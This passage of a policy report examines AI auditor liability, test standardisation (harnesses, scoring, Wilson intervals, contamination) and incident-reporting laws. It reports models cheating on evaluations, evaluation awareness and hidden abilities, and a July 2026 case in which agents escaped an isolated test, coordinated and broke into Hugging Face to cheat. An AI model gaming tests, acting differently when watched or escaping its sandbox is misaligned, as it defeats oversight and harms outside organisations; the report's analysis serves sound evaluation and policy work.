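The best argument for this is that it would have given companies a strong reason to volunteer for certification, but it would also have made a lenient certificate very valuable. The legislature dropped the presumption. Under the final law, a court can treat an audit as relevant but not conclusive evidence. If a hospital sued Heron's developer over a break-in, the developer could point to its clean audit, and the hospital could answer that the auditor had never tested for break-ins.

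The federal draft protects the auditor instead. A licensed IVO could not be sued if a catastrophic risk materialised in a model it had audited, unless its wilful misconduct caused death or serious physical injury. Some protection is probably necessary. If an audit earned a firm $2 million and a disaster could cost it $1 billion, the firm would need the fees from 500 audits to cover one claim, and sensible firms would stay away. But the draft's protection is broad enough to cover careless auditors, so the threat of losing their licence would be nearly the only deterrent to carelessness. The audit section does not give developers matching immunity.

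### Are there enough competent auditors?

The California Chamber of Commerce opposed AB 1405 as premature. Its representative told the same hearing that the field lacked objective standards for judging auditors, and that a registry without them would encourage poor audits and create distrust. The final law partly reflects this concern, since it requires auditors to follow widely recognised industry standards only where appropriate ones exist.

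An earlier version of SB 813 did more to fill that gap. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, it would have created a state commission to publish minimum standards for AI systems and a stricter advanced set. The enacted law instead has the Government Operations Agency develop criteria for choosing auditors, with advice from working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. The engineers know the technology, but their employers may later hire the auditors.

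The delays in the Californian and Illinois laws give firms time to hire and train people, but do not guarantee them much business. If ten developers met the Illinois thresholds, the law would create ten audits a year. Five firms sharing that work equally would have two clients each, and losing one would halve a firm's income from these audits, which makes leniency more tempting. AB 1405 covers AI audits in many industries and may support more firms, but a firm that can check a hiring tool may know nothing about biological weapons. The registry's fees could also deter small firms, because the state may set them high enough to cover the registry's costs. If those costs were $5 million a year and 50 registered auditors split them equally, each would pay $100,000.

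### Building a market without a mandate

Britain and Singapore are trying to build up the supply of auditors before requiring anyone to use them. DSIT estimated in 2024 that 524 firms in Britain offered AI assurance, but only 84 specialised in it. In its September 2025 roadmap, DSIT plans a voluntary code of ethics and a description of the skills that assurance workers need, alongside the £11 million innovation fund. It leans towards certifying individual professionals first, because accrediting whole firms requires agreed standards that mostly do not exist yet. This approach avoids officially endorsing bad methods, but while audits are voluntary, a developer with something to hide has no reason to hire an auditor.

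Singapore has concentrated on giving companies and testers practical experience. In 2025 its AI Verify Foundation and media regulator ran a pilot that paired 17 organisations using generative AI with 16 specialist testing firms. They then opened a permanent Global AI Assurance Sandbox along the same lines. Companies learn what to ask a tester for, and testers work on real products, where much of the difficulty is deciding what counts as a failure for a particular hospital or bank. Participation is voluntary, and most of the tests concern applications built on existing models, so a tester can become very good at this work without learning how to audit the security of a company that trains frontier models.

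## What makes a test standard, and who sets it?

Two firms in Singapore's sandbox could test the same hospital chatbot and report different scores without either making a mistake. One firm might let the chatbot look up drug names, or count a half-right answer as a pass, while the other does not. A hospital that saw only the two scores could not tell whether the chatbot or the test had changed.

Testers have to fix six parts of a test before anyone can compare two results. In the test of whether the hypothetical model Heron can break into a simulated company network, they would be:

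1. Tasks: which networks Heron attacks, and what instructions it receives.
2. Model settings: which version the testers use, whether its safeguards are on, and how much it may reason before it acts.
3. Harness: the software around the model, which gives it tools, reports the results of its actions and determines how much of its earlier work it can see.
4. Attempts: how many times Heron may try each network, and whether one success is enough.
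5. Scoring: who or what judges a success, and what happens if Heron finds the password in a file that the testers left behind by accident.
6. Uncertainty: how far Heron's true success rate could plausibly lie from the measured one.

A standard can fix all six without setting a pass mark, which defines how good a result has to be. Gujarat's legal limit on particles in factory smoke is a pass mark. For Heron, a pass mark might forbid release if the model breaks in on more than 5 per cent of attempts. Engineers can settle most of the method, but a pass mark is a decision about how much risk the public should accept, so elected lawmakers ought to answer for it. Lawmakers need the method before they set the pass mark, because a model that succeeds 5 per cent of the time with one harness may succeed 50 per cent with another.

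### Faulty and leaked tasks

OpenAI published SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks, in August 2024, and AI developers widely used it to report progress. In each task, a model reads a description of a fault in a real open-source program and changes the code to fix it. Software tests that the model cannot see then check the result. To select the tasks, OpenAI had three engineers independently review each of 1,699 candidates.

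OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious flaws in at least 59.4 per cent, or about 82 tasks. The most common flaw was a test that accepted only one way of writing the fix. One test, for example, looked for a function named "get_annotation", a name the task description never mentioned, so many correct solutions failed.

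The 59.4 per cent figure does not apply to the whole set, because the 138 tasks were not a random sample. A model is more likely to fail a task whose test is broken, so the other 362 tasks probably contain a smaller share of flawed tasks. But even if all 362 are sound, 82 of the 500 tasks are flawed. A model that solved every sound task and none of the flawed ones would score 83.6 per cent. The best published score was already 80.9 per cent, which left almost no room to measure further progress.

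Some models also seemed to know the answers. The tasks came from public code that developers use as training data, and all three models that OpenAI probed, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, could reproduce details of certain tasks or their official solutions. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the auditors considered almost impossible, and its written reasoning for one of them drew on knowledge of the program's later release notes. Researchers call this contamination, and it means a higher score may come from memory instead of skill.

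OpenAI recommended a successor, SWE-bench Pro, and then found that it was no better. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30 per cent of SWE-bench Pro's tasks are broken and retracts the recommendation. The best pass rate on the 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months. If 30 per cent are broken, only about 512 are sound, but a model with that pass rate passed 587, so at least 75 of its passes must have been on broken tasks. This can happen because some tests accept incomplete fixes. The rankings company Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects' stored histories, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

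OpenAI's own models compete on these benchmarks, which is a reason for caution about its audits. But it had built one of the tests it criticised and endorsed the other, and it published examples specific enough for others to check.

### One model, two harnesses

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of simple two-dimensional games that a player must work out without instructions. The score depends partly on how many actions the model needs compared with people. In September 2026 its maintainer, the non-profit ARC Prize, tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses. The Standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter also keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condenses the history when it grows too long.

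ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the scores for each level of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model reasons before it acts.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

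The two headline scores, 62.7 and 99.9 per cent, come from runs that differed in effort as well as harness. With both harnesses at maximum effort, the gap is 36 points. Effort affected the score a great deal with the Standard harness but hardly at all with the Provider Adapter, so testers cannot assume that one setting's effect stays the same when they change another.

News reports misleadingly compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with the 7.8 per cent scored by an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Sol's score came from the Standard harness, and admits that the site had made the same comparison. With that harness, Astra scored 62.7 per cent, which is still a very large improvement.

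OpenAI had complained in July about the official harness, which discarded Sol's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to interpret the game from scratch each turn. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), keeping the reasoning and condensing the history raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent. OpenAI argues that testers should use these settings because its products do. ARC Prize replies that using the same plain interface for every company allows a fair comparison, and it now reports both scores.

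Each side is right about a different use of the test. A buyer choosing between models learns more from tests run in a shared harness, or in the harness that comes with each product. A government that wants to know what a skilled attacker could do should test with the best harness it can find, because the attacker will use the best one too. The international network of government AI institutes (NAAIMES) draws a similar distinction in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). It advises testers always to judge answers by the same criteria, but to decide how strictly to standardise prompts and settings based on the purpose of the test.

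### Scoring a model that cheats

METR measures a model's "time horizon" by giving it software tasks of different lengths, where length means the time a skilled person would need. The 50 per cent time horizon is the task length at which METR expects the model to succeed half the time.

In June 2026 METR (2026) tried to measure this for GPT-5.6 Sol and found that the model cheated more often than any public model it had tested with the same harness. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In another, it used its intermediate submissions to learn about the hidden tests. The result depended on how METR scored these attempts:

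- Counting them as failures, which is METR's usual rule, gives a time horizon of 11.3 hours, with a 95 per cent interval of 5 to 40 hours.
- Leaving them out gives 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours.
- Counting them as successes gives more than 270 hours.

The upper end of the second interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work. It is so high because excluding the cheating attempts left METR with no data for several of the longest tasks.

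None of the three rules is clearly correct. A model that cheats on a task might also have been able to solve it honestly, so counting every such attempt as a failure may understate its ability. Counting these attempts as successes credits the model with software skills it may not have, although a security tester would want to know that it can find a way round the rules. METR does not regard any of the figures as robust. It instead based its conclusion that Sol was not far ahead of other models on the long-term trend and on other test results that OpenAI had shared.

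A standard could make every tester use the same scoring rule and publish the number of cheating attempts, but it could not make them equally good at noticing cheating. METR also suspects that the wording of the instructions affects how often a model cheats, in which case two testers using the same rule could still get different results.

### Attempts and uncertainty

Suppose Heron breaks into a network on 20 per cent of its attempts. If it gets ten independent attempts, it has an 89 per cent chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.8¹⁰ = 0.893). Both numbers describe the same model, so a report that gives only "the success rate" could mean either. The higher number is more useful if an attacker can keep trying unnoticed, and the lower one if the first failure sets off an alarm.

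Small numbers of attempts also leave a lot to chance. Say that Heron succeeds in three of ten attempts and its successor in six. The successor looks twice as good. To see how much these results reveal, a tester can calculate a 95 per cent Wilson interval, a range produced by a method that captures the true success rate in roughly 95 of every 100 repetitions of the test. With p for the observed rate, n for the number of attempts and z = 1.96, the formula is:

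[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] ÷ (1 + z²/n)

For three successes this comes to (0.492 ± 0.343) ÷ 1.384, or about 11 to 60 per cent, and for six, (0.792 ± 0.359) ÷ 1.384, or about 31 to 83 per cent. The intervals overlap between 31 and 60 per cent, so both models could have a true success rate of, say, 45 per cent. If they did, chance alone would separate them by three or more successes in about a quarter of such comparisons. The test therefore gives only weak evidence that the successor is better.

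The overlap does not show that the models are equal, either. With the same success rates over 100 attempts each, the intervals shrink to 22–40 and 50–69 per cent and no longer overlap. Intervals can also overlap slightly when a difference is probably real. If two models succeed 40 and 55 times in 100 attempts each, their intervals are 31–50 and 45–64 per cent, yet two equally good models would differ by at least that much only about 4 per cent of the time. A tester comparing two models should calculate the uncertainty of the difference itself.

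All these intervals describe attempts at one network. Estimating how Heron would do against networks in general adds another kind of uncertainty, because the testers might have picked an unusually easy one. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* distinguishes "benchmark accuracy", which is performance on the questions in the test, from "generalized accuracy", which is performance on the wider set of questions they represent. The interval for generalized accuracy is wider. NIST's analysis of 22 models on three benchmarks found pairs of models that may differ significantly on a benchmark's own questions but not on similar questions in general.

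An average can also hide differences in consistency, which matter to someone deciding whether to rely on a model. The models in the NIST analysis scored about 83 per cent on average both on word problems about tables and on a set of logic questions. But on the logic questions, they more often answered the same question correctly on one attempt and incorrectly on another.

### NIST's hidden test data

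Keeping the questions secret is the most direct way to prevent contamination. In July 2026, NIST launched the AI Technology Evaluation (AITE), which tests models on data their developers have never seen (NIST, 2026). Outside organisations contribute a dataset and a task, and developers volunteer their models. NIST runs every model on the same data with the same scoring and publishes the results with measures of uncertainty.

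AITE started with three tests and results from one model. NIST plans to expand it in four phases, accepting very few additional tests and models in the first, a small number in the second and a large number in the third, and continuing to add more in the fourth. NIST eventually wants hundreds of tasks but has set no dates, because the pace depends on its capacity and on how many organisations take part.

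NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)* says that the first tasks require models to interpret images from quantum science, genomics and public safety. These tasks will show little about whether a model can attack a network or deceive its user. NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE) FAQs* warn against expecting similar results on new data and tasks, and say that NIST's reports do not endorse any product.

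Secrecy makes flaws in a test harder to find. In the SWE-bench audits, engineers found the broken tests because they could read them. If a hidden AITE task had a similar flaw, only NIST and the organisation that supplied the data could notice it. NIST could reduce this risk by letting a few outside reviewers inspect the tasks in confidence and by publishing tasks once it stops using them.

### Guidance on running a test

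AITE standardises particular tests. NIST is also drafting voluntary guidance for almost any benchmark with automatic scoring. The draft, AI 800-2, covers how to choose and run a benchmark and how to analyse and report the results. NIST invited comments on it until 31 March 2026 in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*.

The international network built on that draft. It began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and is now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, or NAAIMES. Its ten members are Australia, Britain, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. They agreed on a first list of practices after a meeting in San Diego in December 2025 (NIST, *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas*,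 2026). In July 2026 they published fuller advice for outside evaluators.

Much of the advice concerns mistakes that readers can't detect from the final score. Testers often adjust their prompts and settings to get the best out of a model. If they do this with the same tasks they use for the final score, the settings they choose may suit only those tasks. NAAIMES calls this one of the most common and consequential mistakes. As a rule of thumb for a set of 100 tasks, it suggests that testers explore with two to five, tune with 70 to 80 and keep the remaining 20 or so untouched until the end.

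When one language model grades another's answers, NAAIMES recommends that people also grade a representative sample to check whether the grader is reliable. It also recommends that testers keep complete logs and record the model version, settings and hosting company. A model with the same name can have different abilities on different hosts, for example because one host has compressed the weights to save money.

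A second team could repeat a test from records like these. But the advice covers only automated tests of language models, mostly of their abilities. It leaves out attempts to break a model's safeguards, studies of whether a model helps people do something dangerous, and most of the problems specific to testing agents. These tests matter most for Heron. After the San Diego meeting, UK AISI listed how to test whole AI systems, rather than models, as an open question.

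The institutes are trying to close this gap by running tests together. Their third joint exercise, published in July 2025, tested agents for leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity risks. Britain, Singapore and Japan led the exercise, which aimed to develop better shared methods (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains*, 2025). The EU's AI Office was one of three members that ran the cybersecurity tests (European Commission, *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise*, 2025). South Korea and Singapore have also tested agents for data leaks together (*A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*).

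Joint tests can expose parts of the method that nobody thought to standardize. If two institutes run the same task on the same model and get different results, they can compare logs to find the cause, perhaps a time limit or a translated instruction. The work is slow, and according to UK AISI (2026), AI agents still posed new testing problems for the members when they met in Seoul in 2026.

### Standards with legal weight in Europe

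In the United States, a company can ignore NIST's guidance without breaking the law. European standards for high-risk AI systems will also be voluntary, but once the Commission has accepted a "harmonised" standard, a company that follows it is presumed to meet the AI Act requirements that the standard covers. A company that doesn't follow it must show in some other way that it complies.

In 2023 the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, two European standards organisations that work together, to write these standards. The standards cover areas such as risk management, data quality, accuracy and cybersecurity. The two organisations missed the April 2025 deadline, so companies preparing for the Act had to guess what the finished standards would require. Large companies can afford lawyers for this and can send their own engineers to help write the standards, while small firms usually have to wait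 for the published text.

Harmonised standards are harder to draft because they have legal effect. NIST can revise weak advice with little harm done, but a weak harmonised standard would let companies claim compliance for unsafe systems. The members of a drafting committee also have to agree, and few of the methods they would like to cite are mature.

The most capable general-purpose models come under a separate code of practice, which the EU drew up faster. NAAIMES notes that the code requires a provider's evaluations to be reproducible and to have internal validity (the test measures what it is supposed to) and external validity (the result carries over to real use). The code doesn't prescribe a particular test, which lets providers keep up with new methods but makes their results harder to compare.

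### AILuminate's grades

MLCommons, a consortium of companies and universities, has gone further than most public bodies by attaching grades to a test. Its AILuminate benchmark, first released in full in December 2024, gives a chatbot thousands of prompts in 12 categories of hazard, including violent crime and self-harm. Software checks whether each answer breaks the benchmark's safety rules. Developers can practise on public prompts, but the official grade is based on hidden ones.

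Most of the five grades depend on how a chatbot compares with reference models. A chatbot is "good" if it breaks the rules between half and one and a half times as often as the reference, and "very good" if it does so less than half as often. If the reference broke the rules in 4 per cent of its answers, for example, a chatbot at 3 per cent would be good and one at 1 per cent very good. The grade shows a buyer how a product compares with what is already available, but it is a weaker guide to whether the product is safe enough, because the reference may be poor.

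To earn the top grade, "excellent", a chatbot must keep the share of its answers that break the rules below a fixed limit of 0.1 per cent. It would have to answer about 3,000 prompts without a failure before a tester could be 95 per cent confident that it met this limit. A chatbot that met it could still fail in ways the benchmark does not cover. For instance, version 1.0 judges answers to single prompts, but an attacker can gradually get a chatbot to break the rules over a long conversation.

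### Models that recognise a test

Even a perfectly standardised test can give misleading results if the model recognises that it is being tested. This might happen because the company in the task has an unrealistically tidy network or because the instructions resemble a well-known benchmark. Researchers call this recognition evaluation awareness.

A model's ability to recognise tests can badly distort their results. Suppose a model breaks its operator's rules in 10 per cent of the cases it takes to be real and never when it recognises a test. If it recognises 80 per cent of tests, it will break the rules in only 2 per cent of all tests. More attempts would make this figure more precise, but it would still be 2 per cent.

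METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol reasoned a good deal about its test environment. NAAIMES asks testers to report any such remarks with the results, but there is no settled way to measure awareness that a model does not write down. Testers can get some evidence by running a more realistic and a less realistic version of each task. A large difference in behaviour would suggest that the model had noticed something. If the behaviour is the same, either the model did not react to the test or it recognised both versions as tests.

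Sol's misbehaviour was fairly open, and METR took some comfort from OpenAI having detected and reported it. METR might worry more if a later model appeared to behave much better, because that model could have learned to avoid detection. A better score on a standard test would not rule this out.

Standardisation can make it easier for models to recognise tests, because fixed tasks, familiar wording and published results give the next model more chances to learn what a test looks like. A standard for behavioural tests therefore needs to let testers vary a task's setting while keeping its difficulty and scoring the same. This is difficult to do well, and it makes the results somewhat less comparable.

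### How soon to standardise

Standards take years to write, while a benchmark can go out of date in months. SWE-bench Pro went from hard to nearly exhausted in eight months. When most models score close to 100 per cent, a benchmark no longer distinguishes between them, and the remaining failures may come from faulty tasks. If a law written in 2025 had required a certain score on SWE-bench Verified, companies would now be working to pass a test that its publisher has abandoned.

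There are other good arguments for waiting, too. An early standard can give official backing to a poor method and discourage people from looking for a better one. It may also best suit the languages and uses its writers know. *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap* recommends balancing standardisation against the needs of different languages, cultures and uses. NIST has addressed part of this concern with a draft framework for building tests to suit a particular organisation. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes it as an alternative to "one-size-fits-all tests".

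Waiting to set a standard also has drawbacks. Without one, each developer can choose the harness and number of attempts that make its model look best, and auditors have little to hold companies to. Results collected now may also be useless for later comparison if testers don't record the settings.

Each of the six parts can be set before the others are ready. Reporting rules are ready now, because a requirement to state the harness, number of attempts, treatment of cheating and uncertainty will make sense whatever the next benchmark contains. They are also fairly cheap, though NAAIMES leaves open which of its practices a small evaluator should prioritize if it cannot afford them all.

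A standards body could approve a set of test tasks for a year, say, and then replace it. To keep scores comparable, testers would run the old and new sets on the same few models and measure the difference in difficulty. Each replacement costs money, and someone has to check the new tasks more thoroughly than OpenAI checked SWE-bench Verified.

Pass marks should generally be set only after several teams have repeated a test and found that it predicts something about real use. Governments may not always be able to wait that long. If a model seems able to help someone make a biological weapon, they will have to decide whether its developer may release it, even if the test is imperfect. They can treat a worrying score as a reason for closer examination, but a good score would be a much weaker reason to approve the release, because the testers may have missed an ability or the model may have hidden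 it.

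## Which AI incidents must be reported, to whom and how fast?

When testers miss a dangerous ability, an incident may be the first sign of it. Whether officials hear about the incident depends largely on how the law defines "incident".

*Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*, a Reuters explainer (Merken and Scarcella, 2026), reports that the United States has no general federal duty to disclose dangerous behaviour by a model before it causes concrete harm. Older laws cover some cases. A publicly traded company must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it matters to investors, and all 50 states require companies to tell people about certain leaks of their personal data. But if an agent escapes from a test without exposing such data or affecting investors, its developer may have no clear duty to tell anyone.

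The European Union and three American states have written reporting duties specifically for AI.

| Law | Who reports | Event | Deadline | When the clock starts | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Provider of a high-risk AI system on the EU market | Serious incident | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for a widespread infringement of EU law or serious disruption of critical infrastructure | When the provider or, in some cases, the organisation using the system becomes aware of the incident; the report is due at once if the provider finds a likely causal link sooner | Market surveillance authority of the country where it happened |
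| EU AI Act, Article 55, with the Code of Practice | Provider of a general-purpose model with systemic risk | Serious incident, including a serious cybersecurity breach | Article 55: without undue delay. Code: 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for a cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | When the provider becomes aware of its model's involvement | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
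| California SB 53 | Frontier developer | Critical safety incident | 15 days; 24 hours for imminent risk of death or serious injury | When the developer discovers the incident or the imminent risk | Cal OES; for the 24-hour report, a suitable authority such as the police |
| New York RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Frontier developer | Critical safety incident | 72 hours; 24 hours for imminent risk | When the developer determines that an incident occurred or has facts that support a reasonable belief; for imminent risk, on discovery | DIGIT; for the 24-hour report, a suitable authority |
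| Illinois SB 315, from 1 January 2027 | Frontier developer | Critical safety incident | 72 hours; 24 hours for imminent risk | When the developer has facts that support a reasonable belief; for imminent risk, on discovery | State emergency management agency and attorney general; for the 24-hour report, a suitable authority |

The three states share a definition of a critical safety incident. It appears in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), a database copy of the Act, in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) and in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. Any one of four events is enough:

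1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or alters or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
4. A frontier model uses deception against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to provoke it does not count.

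A "catastrophic risk" is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

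The EU's definition of a "serious incident" is broader. It covers a malfunction that leads, even indirectly, to a death, serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

### When the duties begin

California's duties began on 1 January 2026 (CalMatters, 2025). The EU AI Act's *Article 73* gives 2 August 2026 as its starting date, but the Digital Omnibus, an EU law that took effect in July 2026, postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. Article 73 applies only to high-risk systems, so it probably has little practical effect before then, even if its own date has not moved. The Commission missed the Act's deadline of 2 August 2025 for issuing guidance on Article 73 and published a draft that September.

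The duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The Code of Practice is voluntary, so a provider can meet the Article 55 duty in another way. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), a provider that follows the Code also sends updates every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it.

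Chinese cybersecurity rules that took effect in November 2025 require most network operators to report a major network incident within four hours, whether or not it involves AI. South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most computationally demanding systems to set up a process for monitoring and responding to safety incidents.

### Four choices behind the definitions

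Lawmakers first have to decide whether to require reports only after harm occurs or also when an event raises the risk of harm. AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*, the California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, covered incidents that demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm. The causes it listed included a model acting on its own without a user's request and a critical failure of technical controls. New York's original bill likewise covered events that gave "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm", according to the law firm Willkie (2025).

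Both states adopted a narrower rule. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described SB 53 as a "light-touch" bill, narrower than its predecessor. Governor Hochul complained that New York's bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", and amendments she signed in March 2026 aligned it with California's law (Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026)). Risk remains a trigger only in the fourth event, where it must come with deception.

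A second choice is whether to cover models that the public cannot use. Article 73 applies to systems on the market. The Code applies throughout a model's life, including development, and the state laws also cover models that a developer uses only internally. California's incident form must record whether the event involved internal use. But a model halfway through training may not have reached the states' computing threshold, so its developer could argue that the reporting duty does not apply yet.

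The computing threshold also determines how many companies have to report. The experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter expected its duties to apply to only 5 to 15 providers. In a statement published with the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they warned that hundreds of models could pass the EU's lower threshold within a few years. Article 73 has no computing threshold and applies to high-risk systems. A small company whose hiring software breaks discrimination law could therefore have to report the violation, even though a much more capable chatbot might not count as high-risk.

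A law also has to specify how sure a company must be before it reports. California's deadline runs from when a developer "discovers" an incident, but the Act does not define the word. A cautious developer might count from its first good evidence, and another from the end of its investigation. New York and Illinois leave less room for delay because they require only a reasonable belief. The Code also covers cases in which a provider reasonably suspects that its model caused the harm, as ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) notes. Early reports contain more mistakes, but Article 73 allows an incomplete first report and the state laws allow developers to amend theirs.

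### A fatal crash

Suppose a European city controls its traffic lights with a high-risk system that a software company built on the hypothetical model Heron. On 1 March 2028, the agent running the system ignores an instruction to hold the lights at red, and a driver dies in the resulting crash. The city and the company learn of the death the same day.

At noon on 3 March the software company sends its logs to Heron's developer. They give the developer good reason to believe that Heron acted against its instructions. It confirms this on 9 March. The two companies would have these deadlines:

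- New York and Illinois: noon on 6 March, 72 hours after the developer formed a reasonable belief.
- Article 73: 11 March at the latest, ten days after the software company learned of the death. It must report sooner if it suspects that the system caused the crash.
- The Code: 13 March, ten days after the developer learned of Heron's involvement.
- California: 18 March if the developer "discovered" the incident when it read the logs, or 24 March if it did so when it confirmed the cause.

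If the developer realises at noon on 3 March that the same fault could kill someone else at any moment, under the states' 24-hour rule it must warn a suitable authority by noon on 4 March. The crash happened in Europe, but the state duties cover incidents involving a developer's frontier models and do not require the harm to occur in that state.

Small changes in the facts can remove a duty. If Heron followed its instructions but misjudged the traffic, its developer could reasonably argue that there was no loss of control, and the state duties might not apply. Article 73 would still apply, because a malfunction is enough. If the driver braked in time and nobody was hurt, neither company would normally have to report the near miss, even though the agent did the same thing.

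### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. The models included GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal prototype that OpenAI did not intend to release. KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026) reports that the models had reduced safeguards because the test was supposed to be isolated from the internet.

The agents found a previously unknown flaw in a server that supplied software packages to the test environment, and used the flaw to reach the internet. Diario TI's *OpenAI pide reforzar vigilancia de modelos avanzados* describes how they then used security flaws and login credentials together to enter Hugging Face's systems and get information that would help them cheat on the test. METR later found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged messages, and that about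 700 of them had joined the attack.

OpenAI's technical report dates the attack to 11–13 July. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion, and disclosed it on 16 July without knowing that OpenAI's agents were responsible. OpenAI concluded on 20 July that they probably were, and said so publicly the next day.

### Did anyone have to report it?

California said the break-in did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). The first three parts of the definition make that conclusion easy to understand.

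The first part does not apply because it requires death or bodily injury from interference with a frontier model's weights, and nobody has reported any injury. OpenAI plainly lost control of its agents, but the third part does not apply either because it also requires death or injury.

The agents' conduct fits the second part well, because they carried out a cyberattack without human direction and evaded their developer's control. But the harm was apparently far below 50 serious injuries or $1 billion of property damage. A fall in Hugging Face's value would not have counted toward the $1 billion, because SB 53 excludes lost equity value from property damage, as the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection notes.

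The fourth part is the hardest to dismiss because it does not require anyone to get hurt. The agents subverted OpenAI's controls when they broke out of the test environment. The exception for tests designed to provoke deception probably does not apply, because OpenAI was measuring hacking ability, not testing whether the agents would escape. But the fourth part also requires that the agents used "deceptive techniques" against OpenAI, and exploiting a flaw in a server is more like breaking in than deceiving someone. The case for deception would be stronger if the agents also hid their activity from OpenAI's monitors.

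The deception must also demonstrate a material increase in catastrophic risk. Hundreds of agents attacking an outside company together looks like good evidence of that, but OpenAI could answer that the agents pursued a narrow goal and did limited damage. A developer could therefore decide in good faith that it had nothing to report. If it said nothing, the state might never learn of that decision or have a chance to question it.

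The result would have been the same under New York's and Illinois's laws. Governor J.B. Pritzker signed the Illinois Act on 6 July, five days before the attack began, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The Act covers the same events as California's law but requires companies to report them faster.

In Europe, Article 73 did not fit because the agents were in a developer's internal test, not a high-risk system on the market. The duties for general-purpose models fit much better. BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* gives a five-day deadline for reporting a serious cybersecurity breach, which need not involve injuries or a billion-dollar loss. Counting from 20 July, when OpenAI identified its agents' likely role, an initial report would have been due by 25 July. OpenAI did notify the EU, though the AI Office could not yet have punished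 a failure to do so because its enforcement powers began on 2 August.

### OpenAI's proposed amendment

On 21 August OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53 by requiring developers to monitor frontier models for potential serious incidents during training and evaluation. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* quotes the proposed definition, which covers conduct that could both get past a third party's security controls and compromise its confidential information. OpenAI also asked for stronger protection throughout development to stop models from circumventing a company's internal security.

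After the hack, OpenAI asked California for tighter rules on the kind of testing that had just gone wrong. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, describes this as a reversal by a company that had once opposed the law. Diario TI is more careful, noting that OpenAI's August 2025 letter to Newsom argued for harmonising state rules with federal and international ones and did not mention SB 53 by name.

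The proposal would cover the break-in at Hugging Face, where the agents defeated another company's security and took information, but it would not necessarily require the developer to report it. OpenAI asked for monitoring, and a developer whose monitoring reveals an intrusion may still have no duty to report it under the existing definition. To create that duty, California would also need to add unauthorised access to another organisation's systems to its list of critical safety incidents.

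The proposed definition also would not cover every unwanted act by an agent. An agent that submits false information through a public form may not bypass any security controls or access anything confidential, but it can still waste an emergency service's time or put an innocent person under suspicion.

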